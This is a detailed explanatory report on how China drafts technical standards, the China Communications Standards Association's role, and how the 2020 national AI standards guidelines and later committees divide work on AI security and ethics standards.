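# The China Communications Standards Association and China's 2020 Guidelines for National AI Standards

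## How China makes standards and what the association does

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) is the membership body that drafts technical standards for China's telecommunications sector. Most of its members are equipment makers, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves and publishes most of the standards they write. In 2020 five Chinese government bodies issued guidelines for a national system of AI standards. The guidelines sort future standards by subject but do not assign anyone to draft them. CCSA already covered AI by then. Whether it has a role in the plan depends largely on the type of standard, because Chinese law gives different bodies the power to make different types.

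### National, industry and group standards

Chinese law defines a standard as a technical requirement that needs to be uniform across some field of work. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), adopted by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, sets out who may make standards. It took effect on 1 January 2018 and recognises five kinds: national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards. Provinces and cities make local standards for local conditions, and firms write enterprise standards for themselves. These two kinds play little part in what follows.

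National standards are either mandatory or recommended. Mandatory standards protect health, property, national security and the environment, and nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails them. Recommended standards are voluntary, but a firm that publicly declares a standard for its product is liable in civil law if the product falls short of it. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is responsible for recommended national standards, which carry the mark GB/T. Under Article 11, they may cover basic and general needs, complement a mandatory standard, or guide several industries. Typical subjects include common terminology and general test methods, according to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *国家标准管理办法* (measures on national standards, 2022).

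An industry standard is also only recommended, and the ministry in charge of the industry makes it. Article 12 requires that there be no recommended national standard on the matter and that there be a need for "unified technical requirements within a certain industry nationwide". Even when both conditions are met, the ministry can choose not to make a standard, because the Chinese original, the Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017), uses the verb 可以, "may". The ministry files the finished standard with SAC for the record but does not need SAC's approval.

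National standards therefore take priority, and industry standards fill the gaps. A definition of machine learning meant for hospitals and carmakers as well as phone networks belongs in a national standard. A test for an AI function inside a phone network could well be an industry standard, as long as no national one covers it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's measures on industry standards, *行业标准管理办法* (2023), are stricter. They prohibit industry standards for requirements that span multiple ministries or industries, and they require a ministry to withdraw an industry standard once the corresponding national one takes effect. The measures came into force on 1 June 2024, well after the 2020 guidelines, but the two conditions in Article 12 already applied in 2020.

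Group standards are the newest of the three kinds. The translation of the law quoted above uses the term "community standards", and others use "consortium standards". Under Article 18, associations, chambers of commerce and industry alliances make them for their own members or for anyone who chooses to adopt them. The legislature added the category because the old system produced too little. Tian Shihong (2017), the head of SAC, told legislators in his explanation of the draft law, *关于《中华人民共和国标准化法（修订草案）》的说明*, that the government was making too many standards itself and restricting associations and firms too tightly. By then, SAC had been running a trial with 39 organisations, including CCSA, since July 2015.

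Associations approve group standards in their own name, without a ministry's signature. CCSA (2024) issued 40 of them in a single notice that July, after its technical management committee had passed them and the association had approved them. The notice only recommends them to research, design and manufacturing organisations. An association can write a group standard even where a national standard already exists, and Article 21 encourages associations to set requirements higher than those of the recommended standards.

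| Kind | Mark | Who approves it | When it may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | SAC | For basic and general needs, to complement a mandatory standard, or to lead several industries |
| Industry standard | YD/T (telecom), SJ/T (electronics) | The ministry in charge, here MIIT | Where no recommended national standard exists and one industry needs uniform requirements |
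| Group standard | T/ and the association's initials, as in T/CCSA | The association itself | To meet the needs of the market and of innovation |

### The association and its ministry

Until 1997 the Chinese government planned, funded, drafted and published telecom standards, with its research institutes leading the work. In *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)*, a training presentation for the International Telecommunication Union, Zhao (2018) calls these years the "monopoly period" and describes CCSA as a step towards a market economy, meant to make companies the main force in drafting. The association was established on 18 December 2002, when the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor, approved it with SAC's consent.

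Only organisations can join CCSA. It had 380 members and observers at the end of 2014, according to its annual report, *2014年度报告* (2015). Equipment makers made up 74 per cent of them, research institutes 10 per cent, internet and information service companies 6 per cent, and network operators only 3 per cent. Three operators dominate the Chinese market, so their share of the membership is a poor measure of their influence. CCSA had 338 full members at the end of 2014 and 488 in 2017, on Zhao's figures.

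CCSA is legally a non-profit association, but it works very closely with MIIT. Its chairman at the time, Wu Hequan, described it in the 2014 report as a civil association in which companies are the main body and the government leads. MIIT has had CCSA take in applications for subsidies to work on international standards. When MIIT divided the oversight of telecom standards among more of its departments in 2011, CCSA changed its own workflow to match. An MIIT vice minister, Ke Jixin, spoke at the association's annual work meeting in January 2026, and a former vice minister, Xi Guohua, chairs its strategic guidance committee, according to *CCSA Sets Key Work Directions for 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. It seems fair to say that MIIT gets its telecom standards written through CCSA, by companies and institutes that have their own reasons for taking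 part.

CCSA's organisation chart also shows a route to national standards through two national technical committees, TC485 for communications and TC543 for communications services. Such committees matter because Article 16 of the law requires a technical committee drawn from the interested parties, or a panel of experts if there is none, to draft and examine recommended standards.

Inside CCSA the drafting falls to technical committees, which divide into working groups. Four committees bear on AI:

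- TC1 deals with the internet and its applications. Zhao lists AI among its subjects in 2018, next to data centres, cloud computing, big data and blockchain, although none of its six working groups had AI in its name.
- TC8 deals with network and information security. Its working groups cover wired networks, wireless networks, security management and security infrastructure.
- TC11 deals with mobile applications and terminals, which chiefly means phones and the software on them, and its scope includes their security.
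- TC602 promotes AI technology and standards. It dates from March 2018 and does early research on standards with firms from finance and the car industry as well as telecom, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025).

CCSA's TC1 is separate from the AI standards committee, also called TC1, that MIIT set up in December 2024.

### From a proposal to a YD/T number

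YD/T 6116.1-2024 is a fairly ordinary product of this system. It is the first part of a telecom industry standard on connecting computing power so that customers can find and use capacity from different providers. CCSA (2025) reported in its November newsletter that it organised the work and completed it in 2024. No public account describes every stage of this document's development, but the route for a standard of its type is clear enough.

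A standard begins as a proposal in a working group. One of TC1's groups, on the internal control and audit of IT systems, met in Beijing on 16 October 2025, with more than 30 representatives of telecom operators, technology companies, research institutes and other organisations. They passed five proposals for new standards, nine drafts for comment and two drafts for review. CCSA gathers proposals into an annual plan, which the government examines and approves. MIIT then issues the approved projects in batches. MIIT's *2025年第一批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), the first batch for that year, lists industry and market needs among its grounds for selecting projects, and marks priority projects with one to five stars.

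Once a project is on the plan, the working group drafts the standard and prepares one version for comment, a second for technical review, and a third for the ministry's approval. The 2023 measures require at least 30 days of public comment and bar the people who drafted a standard from reviewing it. Patents can delay a standard at this stage. A member whose patent the standard would involve has to declare whether it will license the patent free of charge, on fair and non-discriminatory terms, or not at all. If the member refuses to license it, Zhao explains, CCSA looks for another technology or may suggest that the authorities revoke the standard.

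MIIT approves and publishes telecom industry standards. In 2011 CCSA was coordinating and reviewing a standard for faster wireless local networks, which became a telecom industry standard when the ministry approved it on 15 February 2012. More often, MIIT approves standards in bulk. In July 2015 it announced 543 industry standards in one notice, including 147 for telecom, more than for any other industry on the list (MIIT 2015). A standard gets its number when it is published. In YD/T 6116.1-2024, YD stands for telecom and T for recommended, 6116 is the serial number, 1 the part and 2024 the year. The government holds the copyright to these standards, while CCSA keeps the copyright to the standards it publishes itself.

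Under the 2023 measures, MIIT has 60 days to file a new standard with SAC. The standard later goes back to CCSA for review, generally within five years. In 2014, for example, CCSA reviewed 696 industry standards from 2009.

CCSA's annual report for 2011, *2011年度报告* (2012), records that the authorities published 292 industry standards and 22 national standards that CCSA had drafted. CCSA also had 125 drafts ready for approval, 193 for review and 218 for comment, and it began research on another 515 items. The 2014 report has the most recent full breakdown, but it counts work completed in the year: 379 industry standards, 9 national standards, 17 of the association's own standards and 60 research reports. MIIT and SAC published 168 standards in 2014. The totals for the two years are not directly comparable, because a standard can leave CCSA in one year and be published in the next. In both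 years, though, industry standards made up more than nine in ten of the national and industry standards combined, so the association's experience is overwhelmingly at the level where MIIT decides.

CCSA now regularly issues its own standards, which were once a sideline. It had issued 72 by the end of 2014 and 146 by the end of 2017, under an older mark, YDB. A wireless phone charging standard it published in 2025 is numbered T/CCSA 708.

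### Two institutes under one ministry

Associations and committees organise the drafting, but research institutes do much of the writing and testing. Two institutes that belong to MIIT appear throughout the history of Chinese AI standards.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's research institute for telecom, has close ties to CCSA. CAICT's institute for cloud computing and big data is working with CCSA to test whether systems meet YD/T 6116.1-2024. CAICT and leading phone and chip companies drafted the wireless charging standard. One of CAICT's department heads leads the working group on internet advertising that CCSA runs with the China Advertising Association.

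The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which has its roots in electronics, works with a different association, the China Electronics Standardization Association, whose group standards carry the mark T/CESA. The association's list of 2024 projects (China Electronics Standardization Association, 2025) lists CESI first among the drafters of many AI standards, covering subjects from computing platforms to large models for finance and the architecture of AI agents. Companies listed after it include Huawei, Ant Group and Baidu.

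Both institutes can also work on national standards. MIIT's *2022年第二批推荐性国家标准制修订计划（征求意见稿）* (2022), a draft plan for recommended national standards, lists CESI as lead drafter of a standard on services for smart manufacturing, under the heading "MIIT (electronics)". It also lists CAICT as second drafter of one of the national car industry committee's standards, on communication between vehicles.

An AI standard can reach MIIT from the electronics side, where it would become an SJ/T standard, or from the telecom side, where it would become a YD/T standard. Article 12 covers the choice between a national and an industry standard, but not which of a ministry's industries should handle a subject that could fall under either. Companies can work with both sides, as Huawei has done by drafting standards alongside both institutes.

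## What the 2020 guidelines cover and whom they name

*Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards System* (2020) is a plan for sorting future AI standards by subject. The English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is 26 pages long. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued the plan with four other bodies: the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which regulates the internet; the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning; the Ministry of Science and Technology; and MIIT, the ministry that oversees CCSA. The document is dated 27 July 2020. The five bodies issued it on 4 August, and it appeared on the central government's website on 9 August.

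CESI had already proposed a framework for AI standards in a 2018 white paper. SESEC (2020) pointed out that the white paper was a standards institute's report and could serve only as a general reference, whereas the new framework came from five central regulators.

### Goals and structure

The guidelines set goals for 2021 and 2023. By 2021 the authorities were to settle the overall design, study general rules for developing standards, and finish early research on more than 20 key standards, including some on ethics. Early research (预研) comes before drafting, so this goal did not require publishing a standard. By 2023 they were to have a first version of the whole system, with priority for urgently needed standards on data, algorithms, systems and services. They were also to have a platform for testing and verification. Ten fields, not including telecom, were to go first: manufacturing, transport,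 finance, security, home furnishing, elder care, environmental protection, education, healthcare and justice. In 2024 MIIT and other agencies issued a new version, which SESEC describes as an overhaul.

The system has eight parts, and an annexed table divides them into entries.

| Part | Subjects | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basics | Terminology, reference architecture, testing and evaluation | 3 |
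| B. Supporting technology and products | Big data, Internet of Things, cloud and edge computing, sensors, storage and transmission equipment | 6 |
| C. Basic software and hardware platforms | AI chips, system software, development frameworks | 3 |
| D. Key general-purpose technology | Machine learning, knowledge graphs, brain-inspired and quantum computing, pattern recognition | 5 |
| E. Key technology for particular fields | Language, speech, computer vision, biometrics, virtual reality, human-computer interaction | 17 |
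| F. Products and services | Robots, vehicles, terminals, services | 4 |
| G. Industry applications | 16 industries, from manufacturing to gaming | 16 |
| H. Security and ethics | Security and privacy protection, ethics | 7 |

These add up to 61, although the figure usually given is 63. The table's numbering runs to 63, but two numbers in part E have no entry of their own in the English version.

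Each entry is a subject on which someone might write standards, and it can be very broad. The speech recognition entry covers dialects, dictation, transcription and speech picked up from across a room, which could easily fill a dozen documents. As SESEC noted, the guidelines do not list standards already issued or planned. Titles of actual standards appear in other documents, such as CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021).

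In the diagram of the system, part A is on the far left and supports all the other parts. Part G is at the top and adapts the other standards to particular industries. Part H is on the far right and is meant to set up a "compliance system for AI". It runs through all the other parts, so a security standard for a robot or a chip can belong both to part H and to the part that covers the product.

### Security and ethics

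Six of the seven entries in part H come under security and privacy protection:

- HAA, basic security, covers AI security concepts and terminology, a reference architecture and basic requirements. These standards are meant to guide all the other security work.
- HAB, data, algorithm and model security, responds to what the guidelines treat as the prominent risks: data security, privacy and the reliability of models. Priorities include the handling of anonymous user data and the security of data labelling.
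- HAC, technology and system security, deals with how developers build AI platforms. It includes open-source frameworks, secure engineering, computing facilities and security technology.
- HAD, security management and services, is about organisations. It covers risk management, supply chains, secure operations and the capabilities of firms that sell security services.
- HAE, security testing and evaluation, asks for basic tests and indicators for models, systems and service platforms, as well as for data security and the risks of applications.
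- HAF, product and application security, applies to particular uses that are mature, widespread or in urgent need of protection. The examples are smart door locks, smart speakers, automated risk control and automated customer service.

The seventh entry, HB, is ethics. It calls for standards on the effects of AI services on "traditional moral ethics and the legal order", and names healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main areas for research. The accompanying box of priorities repeats healthcare and emergency response but omits transport. The entry does not mention bias, transparency or human control. Ethics is more prominent elsewhere in the document. The preamble lists ethical standards among those that should lead the rest, and the 2021 goal includes early research on them. The entry is only a single line in a table, so it is hard to tell what such a standard would require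 of a developer.

The Chinese word 安全 means both security and safety, so English translators have to choose between them. Where the Chinese text has 安全, CSET's translation uses "safe use" for service robots and "security" throughout part H. The "security" among the ten priority fields translates a different word, 安防, which usually refers to guarding and surveillance. "Reliability" also translates two different terms. In HAB it stands for 可信赖, which is closer to "trustworthy", and in the passage on human-computer interaction it stands for 可靠性, the ordinary engineering term.

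This affects how much of part H a telecom body could plausibly take on. CCSA's security committee, TC8, routinely works on hacking and data leaks. The Chinese wording of HAF would also cover a test of whether an AI product might injure its user, which is fairly far from TC8's usual subjects.

### Who is to do the work

The guidelines are meant to steer the writing, revision and coordination of national, industry and group standards. The plan therefore depends on associations for part of its content, but does not name any. The table has columns for a number, up to three levels of type and a description, but none for a responsible body. Neither the English translation nor the Chinese text mentions CCSA, CESI or any particular technical committee, so we can infer little from CCSA's omission about its standing relative to its rivals.

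The five bodies addressed the cover notice, which accompanies the Chinese text, to the provincial authorities for market regulation, the internet, development and reform, science and technology, and industry, and to 有关全国专业标准化技术委员会, "the relevant national technical committees". They told the recipients to carry out the guidelines conscientiously. Industry associations are not on the list. The five bodies did not specify which committees were relevant, so it is unclear whether the notice was meant for the two communications committees through which CCSA has a route to national standards.

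Other notices from the same period were sent to a wider range of organisations. SAC sent its annual work plan, *2020年全国标准化工作要点* (2020), to industry associations as well as government departments. MIIT sent its guidelines for mobile internet standards, *移动互联网综合标准化体系建设指南* (2017), to provincial communications administrations, industry associations and standards organisations. The table of 31 subjects in the mobile internet guidelines also has no column for a responsible body, so its absence from the AI guidelines is not unusual. But the mobile internet guidelines do call on associations to help promote and apply the standards. They also link to project pages on CCSA's website, which suggests that they were compiled partly from the association's records.

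The AI guidelines also have no chapter on implementation. MIIT and SAC included one in their guidelines for smart manufacturing, *国家智能制造标准体系建设指南（2018年版）* (2018), along with an annex of standards already published or in preparation.

MIIT's draft *Guidelines for the Construction of the Online Data Security Standards System*, from April 2020, three months before the AI guidelines, shows how such a document can assign work to CCSA. It covers the telecom and internet sectors, and its implementation chapter calls for organising CCSA, companies, research institutes and universities to develop the industry standards. (The English version calls CCSA the "China Telecommunications Standardization Association".) An annex lists 120 standards and projects, with a column for the organisation in charge. By a count of that column, CCSA has 76 and TC260, the national committee for information security standards,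 has 44.

Two of CCSA's 76 are listed under artificial intelligence. One covers protecting personal information in AI applications on phones and other mobile terminals, and the other covers data security for AI service platforms. Both were being drafted. SESEC reports that MIIT issued the final guidelines on 17 December 2020.

MIIT thus named CCSA in a plan for its own sector in the same year that it co-signed AI guidelines that named no one. The difference in scope is the most likely explanation. A plan for telecom data security has an obvious drafting body, whereas the AI guidelines cover fields from courts to agriculture and needed the agreement of five agencies. The guidelines don't explain the omission, so they don't show that the agencies decided to exclude CCSA. They also don't give CCSA a mandate.

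### Where telecom could come in

Telecom is not among the 16 industries in Part G, which are manufacturing, agriculture, transport, healthcare, education, business, energy, logistics, finance, homes, government, cities, public security, environmental protection, courts and gaming. The Chinese sentence that lists them ends in 等, which can mean "and so on", so the list may not be complete, but the table has codes for only these 16. A standard for software that predicts faults in a mobile network would therefore have no industry entry.

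Telecom subjects appear mainly in part B, which covers the technology that supports AI. The Internet of Things entry (BB) includes the interfaces between sensing devices and AI platforms. The cloud computing entry (BC) includes pooling and scheduling computing resources, which is close to the subject of YD/T 6116.1-2024, the standard on connecting computing power. The entry on edge computing (BD), which processes data near the device that produces it, includes protocols for moving data between devices and the cloud. The last entry in the part (BF) covers equipment for storing and transmitting data.

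Part F has two more areas where CCSA could contribute. The entry on smart vehicles (FB) mentions communication technology and the security of connected vehicles. The entry on smart terminals (FC) covers image recognition, face recognition and AI chips in mobile devices, which is close to the work of TC11, CCSA's committee for phones. Part G also includes some telecom topics. Its priorities for agriculture include the narrowband Internet of Things, which connects simple sensors over mobile networks, and its priorities for transport include communication between vehicles and roads. The guidelines also call for coordination with the separate standards systems for the industrial internet and connected vehicles. CCSA was already active in both areas, as the projects in MIIT's April draft show.

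Each of these entries also concerns industries outside telecom. Carmakers have an interest in connected vehicles and electronics firms in cloud computing, and a national standard could cover either subject for everyone. CCSA's existing work would fit under these entries, but they do not reserve any of that work for CCSA.

Nor do they always give a standard a single place. Take YD/T 4087-2022, a telecom industry standard on the security of face recognition in phones and other mobile terminals. MIIT issued it on 30 September 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. According to a vendor's catalogue entry, *YD/T 4087-2022 English PDF*, it sets out security objectives, an analysis of threats, technical requirements, methods of testing and a classification of security capabilities. It fits at least four entries in the guidelines:

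- FC, smart terminals, because it applies to mobile devices and the entry mentions face recognition.
- ED, biometric recognition, because the face is one of the physical features listed there.
- HAE, security testing and evaluation, because it contains test methods.
- HAF, product and application security, because it protects one use of AI in one kind of product.

The guidelines have no rule for choosing among the four entries. Someone who files the standard under FC will count it as a product standard and may conclude that the telecom sector has done nothing for part H, while someone who files it under HAF will count it as a contribution to AI security. Any tally of how much of the plan CCSA has covered therefore depends partly on who classifies the standards. The standard matches the four entries in subject, but this does not show that MIIT ordered it to fill any of them.

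## Which committees were given AI security and ethics

The 2020 guidelines don't assign the security and ethics standards to any committee, but the committees that might write them have their own mandates. In 2020, the mandates of two national committees covered most of these topics. SC 42 was responsible for AI in general and TC260 for information security. CCSA had an AI committee, TC602, whose remit included security, but it did early research and had no say over national standards. MIIT added its own committee in December 2024, and of the four mandates, only MIIT's plan for that committee explicitly lists ethics.

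### The national committees in 2020

CESI, MIIT's electronics standards institute, led the preparation of the AI standards system. According to its 2021 white paper, CESI worked through the National AI Standardization General Working Group, which brings together companies, universities, research institutes and users. SAC set up the group in January 2018 to plan and coordinate AI standards. By 2019 the group had published a report on AI's ethical risks and was studying how to assess them, according to TC260's *AI Security Standardization White Paper (2019)*.

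SAC approved SC 42 on 18 March 2020, four months before the date on the guidelines. CESI runs the subcommittee's secretariat. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) gives its scope as national standards on "AI foundations, technologies, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products, and applications". The list does not name security or ethics, although a standard on fairness, for example, would fit under trustworthiness. Creating SC 42 formalised existing practice more than it changed it, because its parent committee, TC28, already handled most AI standards under the joint leadership of SAC and MIIT, as SESEC reported in April 2020.

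In its 2019 white paper, TC260 defined AI security standards as those on "AI security, ethics, and privacy protection", a broader scope than the committee's name suggests. Its actual projects were narrower, dealing mainly with biometrics, smart homes and personal data, and it acknowledged in the white paper that China had no official standard yet for the security of AI itself. One project, begun in 2019, set requirements and tests for smart door locks. The 2020 guidelines listed smart door locks as an example under product and application security, so whoever drafted that entry may well have known about TC260's programme.

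TC260's big data security group later came close to treating the security half of part H as its own responsibility. In the group's second white paper on AI security, *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, Yao, Shangguan and colleagues (2023) proposed planning future standards under five headings: common basics, technology and systems, management and services, testing and evaluation, and products and applications. These are nearly identical to five of the six security headings in the guidelines. An appendix lists four existing standards or projects on AI security itself. TC260 is responsible for two, and SC 42 and the China Electronics Standardization Association for one each. CCSA is responsible for none of these, but it is responsible for five of the 29 in a second list of security standards related to AI.

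CESI's 2021 white paper gives CCSA less coverage. It describes the AI work of five national committees, which cover information technology, automation, audio and video, information security, and intelligent transport. It then lists 15 group standards from associations, none of them from CCSA. The white paper's contributors do include telecom organisations, among them CAICT, Huawei, OPPO and a telecom design institute in Beijing.

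CESI is not a neutral observer. It runs the secretariats of both SC 42 and TC260, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), an article by the American standards institute ANSI. It also works with the electronics association, whose standards fill the top of that table. TC260's 2019 white paper did mention CCSA, under "other standardization organizations". It listed CCSA's research on the security of AI service platforms and on face recognition in phones, and described this work as mainly about AI in particular applications. CCSA's absence from CESI's account is therefore weak evidence of how much CCSA was doing, but it suggests that CESI, the institute in charge of the standards system, did not see CCSA as one of its main drafting bodies.

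That had not changed by July 2025, when CESI listed 13 domestic bodies involved in AI standards. The list included the national committees for coal and steel, but not CCSA or either of the two national communications committees. By then, SC 42 had a working group for applications in communications, so telecom companies can help write a national AI standard for their industry without going through CCSA.

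### What CCSA's AI committee does

TC602 is more than two years older than the guidelines. SESEC describes its early research as focused on new AI technology and "security governance", and does not mention ethics. This description dates from 2025, so it may partly reflect the committee's later work rather than its original purpose.

TC602 was therefore already doing the kind of work that the guidelines wanted done by 2021 and could have contributed, but this doesn't show that it was assigned the work. Early research also doesn't determine what becomes an industry standard, because MIIT decides which projects go on its annual plan.

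SC 42 and TC260 are in a stronger position because they draft national standards, which take priority over industry standards. If TC260 finishes a national standard on protecting face data, for example, there is less room for a telecom industry standard on the same subject, however much research TC602 has done.

### New guidelines and a new committee at MIIT

In July 2024, MIIT published a successor to the 2020 guidelines, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which three other agencies co-signed.

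| | 2020 guidelines | 2024 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers, in the order listed | SAC, the cyberspace office, the development and reform commission, the science ministry, MIIT | MIIT, the cyberspace office, the development and reform commission, SAC |
| Security and ethics | Part H, with ethics as a separate branch beside security and privacy | Part G, "safety and governance", with ethics under governance |
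| Drafting body named | None | None |

MIIT moved from last to first in the list of issuing bodies, and the science ministry dropped out. The order of names proves little by itself, but the new title refers to the AI industry, which MIIT oversees. Ethics no longer has a separate branch, but the 2024 text expands the single line of 2020 and calls for standards on ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethical review.

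The new guidelines' only provision on drafting AI standards is that China should "establish and improve technical organizations" for them. They also call for industry associations to help with training and promotion, which CCSA or any other industry association could do.

MIIT was already planning an organisation of the first kind. It published its proposal, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案* (2024), on 1 July, a day before the guidelines appeared on the central government's website. The committee, MIIT/TC1, was to cover five areas:

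- common basics, such as terminology and testing;
- supporting technology, meaning datasets, hardware and software platforms;
- large models, both general and for particular industries;
- operation and management, including guides to using large models;
- security governance, which includes risk prevention, the ethics of science and technology, data security and information security.

The fifth area overlaps with almost everything in part H. MIIT proposed recruiting members from companies, research institutes, universities and associations, and putting the secretariat at CAICT, its telecom research institute.

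The committee that MIIT announced in December 2024 had 41 members, including executives from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, TechNode reported. *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024), by the regulatory news service MLex, summarizes the announced scope as running from testing and datasets to large models and "AI risk". It does not list ethics, data security or information security, which were in the planned scope. MIIT may have narrowed the mandate, or it may have only shortened the list for the announcement.

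MIIT's later actions make a retreat from ethics unlikely. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which lists MIIT as its first author, would require companies and universities to arrange ethics reviews of their AI work. A final trial version followed in April 2026. The *Beijing News* (2026) reported that in June an MIIT official, Fan Bin, told a press conference that the ministry would push forward standards on privacy, risk control and "safety ethics" (安全伦理). However, Fan did not say that MIIT/TC1 would write them.

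### Did the new committee take work from CCSA?

MIIT/TC1 held its first meeting on 27 December 2024. It was the first standardization committee the ministry had ever set up, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. MIIT had long relied on CCSA to organise the drafting of telecom standards, so a committee of its own could easily look like a replacement for CCSA.

Some evidence supports that reading. CCSA's TC602 and the ministry's MIIT/TC1 met in the same week in July 2025, and CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, told them they had achieved coordinated preliminary review of standards and "a clear division of responsibilities". SESEC does not list each committee's tasks, but it describes MIIT/TC1 as responsible for writing and revising industry standards, and TC602 as strong in early research and in building ties across industries.

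The new committee also grew fast. By the end of 2025 it had more than 800 member organisations and eight working groups, which had passed 88 standards, according to SESEC. One standard close to publication sets out benchmark tests for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a robot or another physical body. MIIT/TC1 announced it, but its plan number, 2024-1328T-YD, carries the telecom mark. It is on course to become a YD/T standard, although its subject has no special connection with telecom.

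Other evidence suggests that CCSA's members gained a second route. The new secretariat is at CAICT, CCSA's close partner. Wen Ku is an adviser to MIIT/TC1, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*, so his praise for the division of work comes from someone with a stake in both committees. CCSA's newsletter for August 2024 led with the plan for the new committee and reprinted MIIT's text without comment, which may suggest that CCSA did not see the committee as a rival.

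The same newsletter shows that AI work continued elsewhere in CCSA. CCSA's wireless committee, TC5, has a working group on mobile core networks and AI applications, and its committee for phones, TC11, held a seminar on AI devices in June 2024. The five areas of MIIT's plan include no comparable group for mobile networks. SESEC sees possible competition between MIIT/TC1 and SC 42 but does not mention any with CCSA.

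The two readings are compatible because companies and the association have different interests. A phone maker or CAICT has lost nothing, since it can take a proposal to either committee. CCSA itself has probably lost the lead on general AI industry standards, such as those for large models, while keeping it on those tied to networks and phones. This conclusion is inferred from the committees' mandates, and SESEC's reports name no project that moved from one committee to the other. Comparing who drafted new YD projects on AI before and after December 2024 would be a much better test.

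### TC260's competing plans

MIIT/TC1's planned scope also overlaps with TC260's. In January 2025, a month after MIIT announced its committee, TC260 published a draft plan for AI security standards and invited comments until 21 February. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), the draft is meant to support an AI security governance framework that TC260 released in September 2024 with the backing of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

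The plan sorts risks into two groups. Risks internal to AI concern the security of models and algorithms, of data, and of systems. Risks from its use concern network, physical, cognitive and ethical security. Cognitive security concerns influence on what people see and believe. The plan thus treats ethics as a category of security, as TC260's 2019 definition did, while the 2024 guidelines put it under governance. SESEC reported that the committee had already published 12 recommended national standards on AI security and was working on six more, plus one mandatory standard. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the consultation and shows no final version of the plan.

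CESI's July 2025 report assigns the security of generative AI and the labelling of its output to TC260, and trustworthiness and management to TC28. It lists MIIT/TC1 under key technologies such as machine learning and speech, but not under security, despite the fifth area in MIIT's plan. CESI runs the secretariats of TC260 and TC28, while CAICT runs that of MIIT/TC1, so the report is better evidence of CESI's view than of an agreement between the two.

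TC260 strengthened its position in spring 2026 with WG9, a working group on AI security. It announced the group on 20 March, and Trivium China reported that it was recruiting members. By early April, WG9 had 89 members, including Microsoft's and Siemens's Chinese companies, and was chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its job is to propose a framework for AI security standards and to develop the standards themselves, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). TC260 also has a separate working group on communication security, whose work is close to that of CCSA's TC8.

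At its first meeting, WG9 discussed two mandatory national standards, one for AI services that imitate human companionship and one for AI agents. Agents are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. The second standard would cover agents on phones, tablets and computers and in the cloud, and would set rules on permissions, human intervention in risky operations and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear and that binding rules could come too early. The Cyberspace Administration made the proposal, and China Mobile, one of the three big network operators, is leading the drafting.

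TC11 covers phones, so an operator could have taken a proposal on phone agents to CCSA. But the industry and group standards that CCSA drafts are voluntary. A regulator that wants binding rules has to use a mandatory national standard, and TC260 drafts those for AI security.

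## Which AI standards the telecom sector produced

Most of the telecom sector's known AI standards date from 2022 or later and deal with products, platforms and the running of networks. A few deal with security. In July 2021, a year after the date on the guidelines, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) published a white paper with an appendix that sorts 215 AI standards into the eight parts of the new system. The appendix includes no telecom industry standards (YD/T) and none of the standards that CCSA publishes in its own name (T/CCSA).

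### CESI's list of 215 standards

The 215 entries include published standards, drafts and plans. A count of the appendix gives this distribution:

| Part | Entries | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| A. Basics | 14 | Terminology and testing, 7 each |
| B. Supporting technology and products | 3 | None, with 3 subjects at 1 each |
| C. Basic software and hardware platforms | 6 | AI chips and "other", 3 each |
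| D. Key general-purpose technology | 11 | Machine learning, 8 |
| E. Key technology for particular fields | 60 | Biometrics, 32 |
| F. Products and services | 30 | Robots, 14 |
| G. Industry applications | 58 | Smart cities, 23 |
| H. Security and ethics | 33 | Security and privacy, 32 |

Five standards appear twice, so the number of separate standards is closer to 210. One is a performance test for AI servers, which CESI listed under both testing and smart terminals, though a server is not really a terminal.

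Many entries on the list are much older than the guidelines. The oldest, a vocabulary of basic AI concepts and expert systems, dates from 2001. CESI filled the new categories largely with standards that committees had already written, so a standard's inclusion doesn't show that anyone wrote it because of the guidelines.

Part B of the guidelines, where telecom subjects mainly appear, has only three standards. They cover an Internet of Things interface for smart hotels, simulation services for cloud manufacturing, and identity recognition on smart devices. CESI listed no standards for edge computing.

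Part H has many more entries, but few are specifically about AI. Of the 32 security and privacy entries, 24 were published standards, seven were in development and one was only planned. All but the planned one carry the label "information security technology", which TC260 uses for its standards. Six deal with industrial control systems and four with radio identification tags. Only the planned one mentions AI in its title, and it would set requirements for machine learning that protects private data.

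Eight of the 32 standards on the list deal with mobile terminals, a telecom subject. They cover the security of a phone's overall architecture, operating system, applications and stored data, as well as personal information, biometric identification and the platforms that manage phones. Seven had been published and one was in development. All eight are national standards or projects, whereas CCSA usually drafts industry standards. The list does not name the drafters, though phone makers and CAICT may well have helped write these standards.

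The only entry under ethics is a China Electronics Standardization Association project to develop a model for assessing AI risk. The model covers technical, management and application risks, and its many factors include bias, transparency and how an organisation manages ethical risk. It is closer to a general risk standard than to one on ethics, and it was still in development in 2021.

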